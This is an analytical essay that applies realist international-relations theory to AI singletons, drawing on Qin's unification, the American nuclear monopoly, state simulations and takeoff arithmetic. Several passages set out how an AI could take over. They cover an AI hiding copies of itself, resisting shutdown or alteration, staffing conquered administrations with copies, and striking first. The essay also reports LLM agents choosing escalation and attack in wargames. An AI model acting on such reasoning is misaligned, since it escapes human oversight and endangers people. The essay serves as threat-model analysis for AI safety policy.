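Tinnirello's book chapter *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applies Mearsheimer's theory to AI. It discusses Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Offensive realism gives a strong reason to doubt that governments would honour this principle, because a government that believes its survival depends on relative power can hardly share the most powerful technology in existence with its rivals. The chapter concentrates on military AI and political instability. A reader's summary, *Book review AI safety and security*, objects that the chapter's argument would apply to any highly destructive weapon.

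The objection is fair about arms races, but nuclear weapons made global hegemony harder to achieve because they let a weak state deter a strong one. AI would differ if it made global hegemony achievable. In Mearsheimer's theory, great powers settle for dominating their own regions because they cannot get more, so such a technology would give each of them a reason to seek global hegemony and to fear that another would achieve it first.

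Oceans might be the first obstacle to global rule that an AI system overcomes. Cyberattacks already cross oceans, but they do not hold territory, which is what concerns Mearsheimer. An AI system might not need to send an army, though, if other countries relied on copies of it to run their factories, power grids or armed forces before any conflict began. Those governments could still switch the copies off if they noticed the danger in time and could manage without them.

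Nuclear deterrence is a more serious obstacle. Monteiro allows that a leader able to destroy every other nuclear force in a single strike might replace anarchy with hegemony, though he thinks this unlikely. AI might help to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, but it could also help their owners to hide them. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) notes that AI can improve defences too, for example by detecting threats and automating security. The attacker would have to succeed against every nuclear-armed state at about the same time, while a defender needs only a few surviving missiles to retaliate.

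A sole ruler could also face resistance from the people it rules. The American-led coalition overthrew Saddam Hussein in three weeks but then spent years fighting insurgents. Nationalism makes conquered people hard to rule mainly because an occupier needs so many soldiers, police officers and informers, and AI might do much of their work. That help could matter more than any battlefield advantage, although insurgents would have AI too. A singleton might also avoid the problem by leaving local governments in place and stopping only those that tried to challenge it.

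AI could weaken each of these obstacles, but there is no reason to expect it to weaken them all at the same time. A system that could reach every country but not disarm the nuclear powers would be the strongest actor in history and would still be in anarchy with them.

### An AI that is merely the strongest

Monteiro's theory fits such a system fairly well. Nuclear-armed governments would be its major powers, able to deter the leader and therefore to live with it. Most other governments, companies and weaker AI systems would correspond to his minor powers. If the weaker AIs had goals of their own, they would be in extreme self-help, with no authority to appeal to, no way to be sure what the leader intended and no means of deterring it. They might do better than Iraq, because a nuclear-armed state could agree to shelter them. That would bring back patrons, and with them the risk that a quarrel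 between two AIs would draw in a nuclear power.

Unlike states, weaker AIs might also be able to hide, by copying themselves onto computers that the leader does not watch. The leader would then have a reason to search everyone's computers, and to those it searched this would look much like preparation for a takeover. Some would respond by arming or joining forces. This is the security dilemma again, and it arises even if the leader wants only to be left alone.

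A weaker system told to accept shutdown or alteration would face the choice that Monteiro describes for a state told to give up its nuclear programme. Resisting would probably fail, but complying would certainly end the system's ability to pursue its goals. People who opposed the leading AI might reason the same way if they thought giving up control would be permanent.

The leader would also have reason for fear. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that an advanced AI would be driven to build military systems because it would face enemies. *Book review AI safety and security* lists these enemies, including rival development teams, nation states and any other advanced AI that exists or might exist. Rival AIs would make disengagement much riskier for an AI than for the United States. The United States could withdraw from a region and return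 later, but an AI that left its competitors alone might let one catch up. It would therefore tend towards dominance, the policy that Monteiro says produces resistance.

All this assumes that the AIs care about survival, as realists assume states do. An AI that did not care about being switched off would have no reason to hide or arm, and a leader like that would have no reason to search for rivals unless they threatened something else it valued. Wohlforth's point also applies to AIs. The leader's position would permit conflict with weaker actors, but whether conflict occurred would depend largely on the leader's goals.

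### When no rival is left

Under a singleton, the source of fear that realists describe disappears. Mearsheimer, quoted in India's World's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, argues that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete" because nobody above them can protect them. A singleton could protect its subjects from one another, and by definition none of them could overthrow it. Waltz accepts that politics in such a transformed system would need a different name and that history could not be used to predict it. Monteiro likewise says his theory no longer applies once one state controls the foreign policy of all the others.

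The subjects of a singleton would still have the singleton to fear. A minor power today can hope to acquire a deterrent or outlast the leader's dominance. The subjects could do neither, so their fear might be greater than any state's and still not cause an arms race. Realists predict behaviour from both fear and the ability to act on it, and the subjects would lack that ability.

A singleton would be secure only as long as it kept preventing new challengers. The closest parallel is Mearsheimer's regional hegemon, which has defeated every neighbour but still spends heavily to stop a peer from arising in another region. A singleton would have no other regions to worry about, unless it sent colonies far enough into space to escape its control. But someone might secretly build a new AI, or part of the singleton's own system might break away. Guarding against these threats could involve as much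 surveillance and force as rivalry does.

Realist theory is poorly suited to predicting how such a struggle would go. Structural realists treat each state as a single actor and set aside what happens inside it, a simplification that Slenzok criticises in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*. A singleton's troubles would all be internal, and the most likely ones (revolt, secession, disobedient agents and quarrels over succession) are the subject of research on governments and civil wars.

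Realism also cannot predict what a singleton would do with its power. When there are several great powers, the danger they pose to one another limits each one's choices. Monteiro finds that a sole great power can choose among three quite different strategies. A singleton would have no rivals to constrain it, so its conduct would depend on what it wanted. It might keep accumulating power because power is useful for other ends, but fear of rivals would not explain this.

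## The historical record of many powers becoming one

Realists drew most of their theory from modern Europe, where the Habsburgs, Napoleon and Hitler all tried to dominate the continent and failed. Elsewhere such attempts have often succeeded. China's separate states fought and allied with one another for more than four centuries, until one of them, Qin, conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE. The United States, by contrast, was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union.

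### Eight state systems outside modern Europe

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents eight case studies of international systems that most realists had ignored. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), explains the definitions it uses.

The study treats a group of states as a system when each has to take account of what the others do. Anything that acted independently abroad counts as a member, especially if it had its own armed forces, so tribes and city-states count alongside empires. Hegemony means one actor's effective control over another's foreign policy. Once a single actor dominates most of a system politically and militarily, the study classes the whole system as mainly hierarchical. Rome qualifies, even though the Parthian Empire and the larger German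 tribes stayed outside its control. A singleton would have to meet a much higher bar, because it could leave no one outside its control.

The study defines balancing strictly. An alliance counts only if its members mean to stop a state that could come to dominate the whole system. Joining the strongest power against a hated neighbour does not count as balancing, but copying that power's methods to keep up with it does. The study looked separately at whether states tried to balance and whether the system stayed balanced, since states can try and fail.

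The table lists the systems they chose, with the fate of the leading power in each.

| System | Period studied | The leading power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the region | Babylonians and Medes destroyed it by 609 BCE |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece | Never dominated this system |
| Mediterranean (two studies) | Rise of Rome | Rome came to rule nearly all of it | The western half broke up in the fifth century CE |
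| India | About 600–232 BCE | The Maurya dynasty ruled most of the subcontinent | Its empire broke up within about 50 years |
| China | 656–221 BCE | Qin conquered every rival | Qin fell by 206 BCE, and the Han dynasty reunited the country |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | The Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions | Spain conquered both in the 1520s and 1530s |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China stood above Korea and Vietnam, which governed themselves | Western powers and Japan ended the arrangement in the nineteenth century |

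As Kaufman and colleagues put it, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance." States often resisted, but not together or not in time. Each would benefit if somebody stopped the rising power, so each was tempted to leave the fighting to others. They were also often unsure which state was the real danger, and weakening one contender could help another become dominant.

Even a large coalition could lose. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a series on a history blog, describes how Rome defeated an alliance of Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls between 298 and 290 BCE. It also notes that the Greeks balanced successfully against Athens, Sparta and Thebes in turn before failing against Macedon.

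In the team's account, lasting domination went with two conditions. The conqueror had to be able to govern what it took and draw soldiers and taxes from it, so that each conquest supplied resources for the next. The system also had to stay closed to new great powers from outside. Europe did not meet the second condition, because Russia and later the United States joined the contest whenever one state came close to winning it. Geography had no consistent effect. The Aegean helped to keep Persia out of Greece, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean for transport.

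An alliance destroyed Assyria, a dominant state, whereas Brooks and Wohlforth, writing in the debate on American power, found no modern coalition that had overthrown an already dominant state. However, civil war had already weakened Assyria, and the Babylonians in the alliance were rebelling subjects rather than an outside power.

The study is strong evidence that balancing is not a law of nature, but it probably makes domination look more common than it was. Empires leave archives and monuments, so historians know far more about regions that had an empire than about regions where small states lasted for centuries. Two of the eight cases also cover the rise of the same empire, Rome. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and likewise concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. In a 2009 post on the blog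 Duck of Minerva, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, he allowed that a weak version of the theory might survive if it dropped Waltz's predictions about how whole systems turn out.

All these systems were regional, so outsiders could arrive, as the Spanish did in Mexico and Peru. A singleton would face challengers only from within.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

For three centuries the Chinese states behaved much as Waltz would expect. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each grew strong and sought dominance, and each failed because other states allied against it, it overextended itself or its leaders quarrelled. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), asks why the same checks did not stop Qin.

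Qin began as a weak state on the western edge of the system and had lost strategic land to Wei. From 356 BCE its rulers reorganised the country for war. They replaced nobles with appointed officials and set up prefectures, counties, townships and villages so that the court could reach individual households. They gave land to every registered man, then taxed nearly everything he produced beyond what his family needed to live. Every man also owed military service. The state rewarded victorious soldiers with land and honours and punished deserters with torture or death. Qin's rulers copied most of these measures from rivals, chiefly Wei, but applied them more thoroughly than any other state had.

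By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power before 356 BCE. Between then and 221 BCE, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51.

From the 330s BCE some diplomats urged the six other main states to unite against Qin, but allies came to the aid of Qin's victims in only eight of its 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. The six states were partly to blame, because they fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars while Qin took nearby land. For decades the most obvious threat was Qi, which was stronger than Qin until about 288 BCE. Qin encouraged the others to turn on Qi, and a coalition crushed it in 284 BCE. Qin stood out as the main danger only after that, when most of the states that might have stopped it were badly weakened.

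Qin's agents also worked to split its enemies. In 312 BCE Qin's king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about a third of a mile) to abandon his alliance with Qi. Chu accepted but received only six *li*. Its furious king attacked Qin twice without proper planning and lost both times, while Qi looked on. In 260 BCE Qin could not beat the army of Zhao, so it bribed officials at Zhao's court to have the army's commander dismissed, and then won a crushing victory. In 247 BCE a general from Wei defeated Qin at the head of the only anti-Qin alliance with a unified command, and Qin had him dismissed in the same way. No effective alliance formed after that.

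Writers collected many of these stories long afterwards, some as models of clever persuasion, so the details are less reliable than the overall course of the wars. That course still supports Hui's main point that balancing depends on what states do to encourage or prevent it. Qin also killed captured soldiers in large numbers, which kept defeated states from recovering. By 257 BCE it held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states together could no longer match it. From 236 BCE it attacked them one after another, bribing the rest to stay out, and conquered all six between 230 and 221.

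Absorbing the conquered lands was easier than it would have been in Europe. The defeated states already had officials, tax registers and local districts, so Qin could turn them into prefectures and counties. Earlier wars had shrunk Han and Wei to the size of a single prefecture each. According to The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008), Confucian thinkers had wanted unification by virtue, and Mencius expected the unifier to be a ruler who did not enjoy killing.

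The Qin dynasty lasted only fifteen years. Hui explains that no rival was left to balance against Qin, but the burden of expansion kept growing. The First Emperor wanted to rule "all under heaven" and sent armies across several frontiers at once. To support these campaigns, his subjects bore crushing taxes, military service and forced labour. Obeying could mean starvation or death, so people had little to lose by revolting. When the emperor died, rebellions spread across the country, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BCE.

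The Han dynasty then rebuilt the empire using the administration Qin had created. China split up more than once in later centuries, but it was repeatedly reunited under a single government. The ruling house was therefore much less durable than the kind of rule it had established. Likewise, the agency in charge of a singleton might fall without the world returning to anarchy for long.

Hui compares Qin with Europe to show that neither China's unification nor Europe's division was inevitable. French and Habsburg kings raised troops and money quickly by hiring mercenaries, borrowing heavily and selling public offices, but these methods later weakened their states. Their wars seldom ended decisively. Revolutionary France introduced conscription and direct rule and came close to controlling the continent under Napoleon, but he still relied on allies. Half of the 600,000 soldiers he took to Russia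 in 1812 came from other countries, many of which then changed sides. Qin raised an army from its own people that ancient sources also put at 600,000, although France probably had more people than all the warring states combined.

Hui may give too little weight to geography and culture, because a comparison of only two systems cannot separate their effects from those of reform. Her explanation does fit the timing within China, since Qin's fortunes changed after the reforms of 356 BCE while its location stayed the same.

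The most useful part of the story for AI is that Qin's rivals already knew its methods. By the time the six states felt the need for such reforms, they had lost too much land and too many people to carry them out. Followers who can copy a leader are expected to catch up, as Qin itself had done, but an AI developer might be in the six states' position if it had read every published method while the leader controlled most of the chips.

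### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and nobody else had one until the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The monopoly was much less useful than it sounds. According to declassified American figures, the United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. When David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, briefed President Truman in April 1947, none of the bombs was assembled. In 1948, only about thirty bombers could carry them.

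In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of the current war plan, which called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The officers expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a fall of 30 to 40 per cent in Soviet industrial capacity, but not surrender. They also thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, where American forces were thin because the United States had demobilised most of its 12 million troops after the Second World War.

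The Soviet Union did not act as if it faced an irresistible power. In June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, and it kept the blockade up for almost a year. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The United States broke the blockade with an airlift.

Several prominent people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any that tried to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war if Moscow refused international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the Soviets should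 be ordered to leave Berlin and eastern Germany, under threat of having their cities razed. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, favoured attacking first.

Truman's government tried negotiation. In June 1946 its envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activity in the world and have the power to inspect. No country could have vetoed punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system worked. The authority would have stood above the states in one field, which would have been a small step out of anarchy. The Soviet government wanted the American bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Each side was being asked to disarm or accept inspection in return for promises that nobody could enforce.

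The United States never gave the Soviet Union an ultimatum, partly because it would probably not have worked. The United States had few bombs, and its planners did not know where most Soviet atomic sites were. Many officials also thought a surprise attack was wrong. The policy paper NSC 68, which Truman's advisers wrote in 1950, rejected preventive war because it would not force a surrender and would be repugnant to many Americans. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, that year after he spoke openly in favour of striking first.

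American leaders also thought they had more time. Groves had guessed that the Soviet Union would need up to twenty years to build a bomb, and as late as July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested one a few weeks later. It was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, whose design Soviet scientists knew from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The Soviet Union also had capable physicists and put enormous resources into producing uranium and plutonium. But the theft shows how fast a lead can disappear when the hard part is information that can be copied, such as a bomb design or the parameters of an AI model.

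It is difficult to tell how much of this restraint was moral and how much was practical, since both kinds of reason favored it. The next few years help a little to separate them. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand warheads, while the Soviet Union had little more than a hundred and few ways to deliver them to American cities. That September, President Eisenhower wondered in writing whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His government rejected preventive war the following year. American superiority was then greater than it had been during most of the monopoly, so weakness alone does not explain why the United States held back. But an attack would still have done great harm to Europe, so the case is little evidence of how a government would behave if it could win with few losses.

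### Bostrom on why an AI might not hold back

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the nuclear monopoly to ask why human organisations might decline to use a decisive strategic advantage. He lists limited goals, decision rules that do not aim for the best result, uncertainty, trouble coordinating internally and the drawbacks of taking over. He argues that each would restrain an AI less than a human organisation.

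People rarely bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state usually will not risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold gain. This is because most resources matter less the more one has. An AI could value each extra unit as much as the last and accept such gambles. People also follow rules that forbid some acts whatever the benefit, settle for what is good enough, or act out a role they identify with. Bostrom says an artificial agent need not do any of this.

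This part of the argument shows that an AI "need not" have modest goals or moral rules, but it still could have them. Developers train today's systems largely on human writing and then on examples of conduct they approve of, which may instil something like human limits. No one knows whether those limits would hold if breaking them offered control of the world. The argument does show that we can't infer AI restraint from human restraint.

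Uncertainty deters people from irreversible, unprecedented acts, since revolutions often turn out differently than their leaders promised. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to foresee the consequences of such acts more clearly. That is plausible for a system far beyond everyone else, but the decision might come much earlier, when the AI's advantage was still in doubt. A system only somewhat ahead would have to guess about secret weapons and rival AIs, with no earlier takeover to learn from. The Americans misjudged the Soviet bomb because they lacked information, and being smarter would have made up for only some of that.

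Bostrom illustrates the coordination problem with a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and shut out the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could turn on the remaining fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to keep to the existing rules, but a single unified AI would not face this problem.

This is his strongest contrast with states, but it depends on the AI really being one agent. A system that ran as millions of copies might avoid the problem if all of them wanted the same result. If each copy wanted the result for itself, or if the copies diverged as they learned different things, some would have reason to fear the others. An AI that needed human allies to run power stations or command soldiers would still face the conspirators' problem.

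The last item on the list is the harm that domination would cause, which the American case suggests mattered a great deal. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead in technology that it could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to accept unification through extremely effective propaganda. A first strike would then be much more tempting, both to an AI and to the people who control one. Even a government with scruples might find it easier to act, because the main moral objection in 1949 was the number of people who would die.

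The historical record partly supports Bostrom. Qin's leaders were human, and neither moral rules nor contentment stopped them. They had a strong advantage that grew as they used it, whereas using the American advantage would have brought heavy losses and probably ruined the allies it was supposed to protect. Two cases so far apart in time cannot settle which cause matters most, but the difference between them is easier to explain by the losses domination would have brought than by the leaders' ambition.

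Neither Qin nor the United States could copy itself, which limits how far either case can guide expectations about AI. Qin had to govern through tens of thousands of officials with their own families, home districts and ambitions, and it could not produce loyal ones on demand. An AI could staff a conquered administration with copies of itself as fast as it could obtain computers. Qin ended the royal house of Chu as a power by taking its territory, but a defeated AI might also use copying and leave a hidden copy behind.

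## Computer simulations of whether anarchy collapses into one power

China's warring states became one empire and Europe's states did not, but each history happened only once, so we can't tell how often the same starting position would have led to the same result. Researchers can rerun a simulation as many times as they like. Since the 1970s, political scientists have simulated maps of small states that fight and absorb one another to see whether one state takes over the whole map.

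These programs are agent-based models. The programmer writes rules for each agent, in this case a state, and the computer calculates what happens when all the agents follow them at once. Pepinsky (2005), in *From Agents to Outcomes*, compares this to simulating air particles and a wing. The engineer specifies how particles push on each other and on the wing, and at a high enough speed the wing rises, although the program has no rule that makes it rise. Similarly, a researcher can specify when states attack and what the winner gets, without specifying how many states will survive.

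### From hexagons to Cederman's grid

Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built the pioneering model, "Machiavelli in Machina" (1977), on a map of hexagons. A state that defeated its neighbour took over all of it. Cusack and Stoll developed this design in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990). They thought that the main concepts of power politics were vague, and that programming them would force researchers to be exact. To program states that "balance", for example, a researcher has to decide which state joins which side and when.

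Lars-Erik Cederman went further back and asked where great powers come from, in the article "Emergent Polarity" (1994) and the book *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997). Cederman (2002) later explained in *Endogenizing geopolitical boundaries with agent-based modeling* that it makes sense to treat states as fixed while borders are stable, but not when borders change quickly, as they did at the end of the Cold War. The book's model therefore starts with tiny states on a 20-by-20 grid and lets larger ones form.

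The political scientist David Lazer set out the model's rules in a 2001 review. Some states are predators and the rest are status quo states, which do not start wars. In every round each state receives a random amount of resources for attack and defence. A predator attacks a neighbour if its total resources exceed the neighbour's by a certain ratio, and conquers it if its resources at the point of attack also exceed the neighbour's by a certain ratio. A state that is stronger overall can therefore still fail if its forces are elsewhere.

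The second condition matters because some rules make unification inevitable. In a simple simulation that Pepinsky uses as an illustration, a square attacks a neighbour, and each has an even chance of absorbing the other. If war never stops and conquered land never breaks away, one state must eventually own the map, because every war removes a state and nothing creates a new one. Several states can survive indefinitely only if the rules sometimes stop states from attacking or allow large ones to break up.

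The share of runs that end in one power therefore depends on the settings, and it is little evidence of how likely unification is in the real world. The early shares are also imprecise. *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, a later simulation study, lists earlier work that includes all three of these models and notes that most of it rested on a small number of runs. The simulations can show more reliably which settings make unification more or less likely.

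### Why strong defences can produce one empire

Realists consider defensive alliances and defence dominance, in which defending territory is easier than taking it, to be stabilising. In Cederman's simulations, both made it more likely that a single empire would take over. Lazer explains that they slow down every predator, but a predator that still reaches a critical size faces no comparable rival, because the same conditions have kept its potential rivals small.

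In a simplified version with invented numbers, every square yields 1, 2 or 3 units of resources each round, with equal probability, and a state's total is the sum of its squares. A predator conquers a neighbour whenever its total is at least a fixed multiple of the neighbour's. The multiple is one and a half if attack is fairly easy and three if defence is strongly favoured.

A predator with one square has nine equally likely combinations of its own yield and its neighbour's. It wins in three of them under the easy rule (2 against 1, 3 against 1 and 3 against 2) and in only one under the hard rule (3 against 1). The same counting for larger predators gives these chances of conquering a one-square neighbour in a given round.

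| Predator's size | Attack easy (1.5 to 1) | Defence favoured (3 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 33% | 11% |
| 2 squares | 74% | 33% |
| 3 squares | 95% | 56% |
| 4 squares | Over 99% | 77% |

If ten predators each attack one neighbour in the first round, about three will grow under the easy rule, but only about one under the hard rule. That predator has tripled its chance of winning its next war, while the other nine have the same chance as before. By the time another predator wins a war, the first may have four squares and be winning most of its wars.

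Alliances similarly hinder small predators much more than the large ones that most need stopping. Suppose attack is easy, but a one-square state can add the resources of a one-square ally to its own. A one-square predator's chance of success falls from 33 per cent to about 4 per cent, because it now needs a yield of 3 while both defenders get 1. A four-square predator's chance falls only from over 99 per cent to about 82 per cent.

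The result might not hold if two empires of 20 squares each have already formed. Good and bad yields mostly cancel out over 20 squares, so one empire gains the necessary advantage only about once in 400 rounds even under the easy rule, and practically never under the hard rule. Strong defences thus protect a second great power that already exists, even though they make it harder for one to arise.

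Lazer raised this question about the original model. He noted that realists write about worlds with a few great powers, and that it would be useful to test the finding on only the runs in which several had emerged. He also pointed out that a large state's resources fluctuate less than a small one's simply because Cederman adds up independent squares, and that two large predators are therefore more stable neighbours than two small ones. This assumption is built into the program, but whether it is true of real states is an empirical question.

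### Greed, the cost of war and the spoils

Having few predators can also make conquest either less or more likely. Status quo states do not set out to expand, so a world with few predators has fewer states that might try to conquer it, but also fewer that could grow large enough to stop a predator that starts to succeed. Restraint by most states is therefore a safeguard only if those states are prepared to act together against a predator, and in the historical cases they often failed to do so in time.

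A simulation can have war destroy part of what the victor wins. If conquered squares in the same example permanently yielded only half as much, a predator would have to conquer four neighbours instead of two before its average total was three times that of a single square. If war destroyed everything, conquest would remove neighbours without making the conqueror any stronger. Damage that heals after a few rounds would delay an empire but would not prevent it.

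How much territory the winner of a war takes affects how suddenly the balance of power can shift. In Bremer and Mihalka's model, as Pepinsky notes, the winner takes an entire neighbour, but in a model Cederman published in 2003 it takes only part of one. If one of two 20-square empires takes all of the other's territory, it has 40 squares and no rival. If it takes one square, it leads by 21 to 19, and the loser has time to recover or find allies. Allies also have to divide what they win. Dividing it equally keeps them level, while dividing it in proportion to strength leaves the strongest ally as far ahead as before.

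Large states may also be less efficient. Cederman tried a variant in which they extract fewer resources per square. In the simplified example, if resources grew only with the square root of territory, a predator would need nine squares instead of three to be three times as strong as a one-square neighbour. The predator would probably take much longer to reach the point where each conquest makes the next easier, which would give rivals more time to reach it too.

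None of these simulations include mountains, rivers or languages. Lazer mentions the formation of Germany and Italy as cases where natural and human boundaries limited how far a state expanded. In simulations on a map with Eurasia's real mountains and farmland, states tend to unify in China and remain divided in Europe. Either the mountains or the location of the most productive farmland, including a large core area in northern China, is enough to produce this difference. A model can therefore reproduce history without showing which cause was at work.

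### How far to trust the results

Pepinsky mainly objects that simulated data reflect the theory that produced them and so cannot test it. If a programmer assumes that states are the only agents and care only about power, the program can show what follows from realism, but not whether realism is true. He also criticises the simulations for using flat maps with edges, unlike the Earth, and for letting states fight only their neighbours. Studies of real wars found that states fight the enemies of their allies more often than adjacent states. Cederman acknowledged this in 2003 but kept the rule.

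A model is somewhat more credible if it reproduces a real pattern that its author did not write into the rules. Cederman (2001) tested a model this way in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*. Wars, like earthquakes, are mostly small, with fewer large ones and very few enormous ones, and his simulated wars followed the same kind of pattern. This is better evidence than a plausible story, but models with quite different rules might also pass the test and still produce different results about whether one empire wins.

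Small errors can also change a simulation's outcome. Lazer recalls how Christopher Langton, a founder of the field of artificial life, tried to have a hundred students act out Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules for the squares of a grid produce elaborate moving patterns. Somebody always made a mistake, the patterns fell apart, and Langton gave up after almost an hour. For simulations of states, Lazer recommends varying the settings widely to see whether a result survives. He credits Cederman with doing more of this than most, but Cederman warned against too much confidence in how robust his results were.

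### Language models in security games

In 2026 two researchers replaced the simple rules with large language models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models play 320 games in which each player either attacked or did nothing in every round. Players did best by attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and worst when they were attacked while doing nothing. War broke out in 65 per cent of games with two players and 81.3 per cent with three. With two players, it fell to 42.5 per cent when they could exchange messages and rose to 100 per cent when they knew which round would be the last. Part of the increase with three players comes from having one more player who might attack. If every player attacked independently and equally often, war in 65 per cent of two-player games would imply war in about 79 per cent of three-player games.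 Differences between the models would lower that figure, and the players' written reasoning shifted towards striking first, so a third player may also make each player more likely to attack.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Every game had a winner, partly because games without a knockout went to the player with the better final position. Neither Payne nor Chupilkin set out to test rule by a single power. Chupilkin's games end with the first attack, so no player can conquer another, and Payne's have no third state that could resist the winner or be ruled by it.

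### What carries over to artificial agents

The language-model experiments come closer to the question in one respect, because the agents choose their own moves instead of following a few written rules. But the agents cannot grow stronger, which is a serious limitation. An experiment on anarchy among AIs would need agents that can do both, so that an early victory made later ones easier and weaker agents could decide whether to unite, submit or hide.

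Cederman's result is still a useful warning for AI policy. Restrictions that slow down every developer resemble strong defences in his model. If one developer overcomes or ignores them, no other may be large enough to stop it. Measures that make attack harder would be safer once several AI systems of similar strength exist. This is an inference from a simulation on a grid of squares, and it depends on the leader's early gains making later gains easier.

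Two features of AI don't fit the map. Cyberattacks would let an AI choose the weakest target anywhere, but their reach would also expose it to all its opponents from the start. The rules that Lazer describes also leave out theft and copying, which could let an AI that is behind escape the trap that keeps small states small.

The other feature is the stability of large rivals. Simulated empires rarely gain a sudden advantage over each other, because a good harvest in one square is offset by a bad one elsewhere. An improvement to an AI system, by contrast, can reach all its copies at once. If each 20-square empire in the worked example drew a single number for all its land, one or the other would gain the advantage needed for an easy conquest in two rounds out of three, instead of about one round in 400. Two AI systems could be evenly matched for a long time until a discovery that only one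 of them had put it far ahead.

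## Models of how a short lead in AI could become decisive

The lead a developer gets from a discovery depends on how long its rivals need to catch up and how much the developer gains in the meantime. Nick Bostrom bases much of his case for a singleton on these two quantities in *Superintelligence*. He calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human a takeoff, and argues that in a fast takeoff even a small lead could determine who rules.

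### Bostrom's case for the first project

In Bostrom's scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The rate at which a system improves equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. People supply the effort at first. Once the AI does most of the work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast as the effort.

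If a takeoff lasts a few days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts, because rival projects are rarely within days of each other. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be under way at once and none is likely to get far ahead. A moderate takeoff could lead to either outcome.

A student dissertation by Wu (2022), *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, sets out Bostrom's further reasons for expecting the first project to keep its lead. Human organisations lose efficiency as they grow, because members pursue private interests and messages pass through more layers, whereas the parts of one AI could all share its goals. Such an AI would also have no disloyal employees to leak its secrets. A rival that learned the leader's method might still need months to switch to it, because a new method can require different equipment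 and a different design.

The point about loyalty applies only to an AI that already runs itself. At the start of a takeoff, the leader is still a company or government programme with human staff, so it would be least able to keep secrets when its lead was smallest.

### The arithmetic of a lead

If the leader's capability doubles every *d* months and a follower reaches each level *L* months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d), because the lead spans L/d doublings. The table gives some values, counting four months as 17 weeks.

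| Lead time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2 times | 19 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 16 times | About 130,000 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | About 4,100 times | Over 2 quadrillion times |

The follower is four months behind in every column of the middle row. The columns differ only in the pace of progress, and a faster pace turns a modest advantage into an enormous one.

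The formula holds only if the lead in time stays constant. Copying and theft shorten it. The leader may lengthen it by using an AI the follower doesn't yet have or by interfering with the follower's work.

Progress also has to be steady. If it speeds up, the leader's advantage is larger than the starting pace implies. Suppose capability takes four months to double, then two months, then one. After seven months the leader has doubled three times, while a follower four months behind hasn't finished its first doubling. The leader is nearly five times as capable, whereas a steady four-month doubling would have made it only twice as capable. If progress slows, the advantage is smaller than the starting pace implies, and the follower closes the gap once the leader approaches a limit. The table's entry of 2 quadrillion is absurd because no real process doubles every week for a year.

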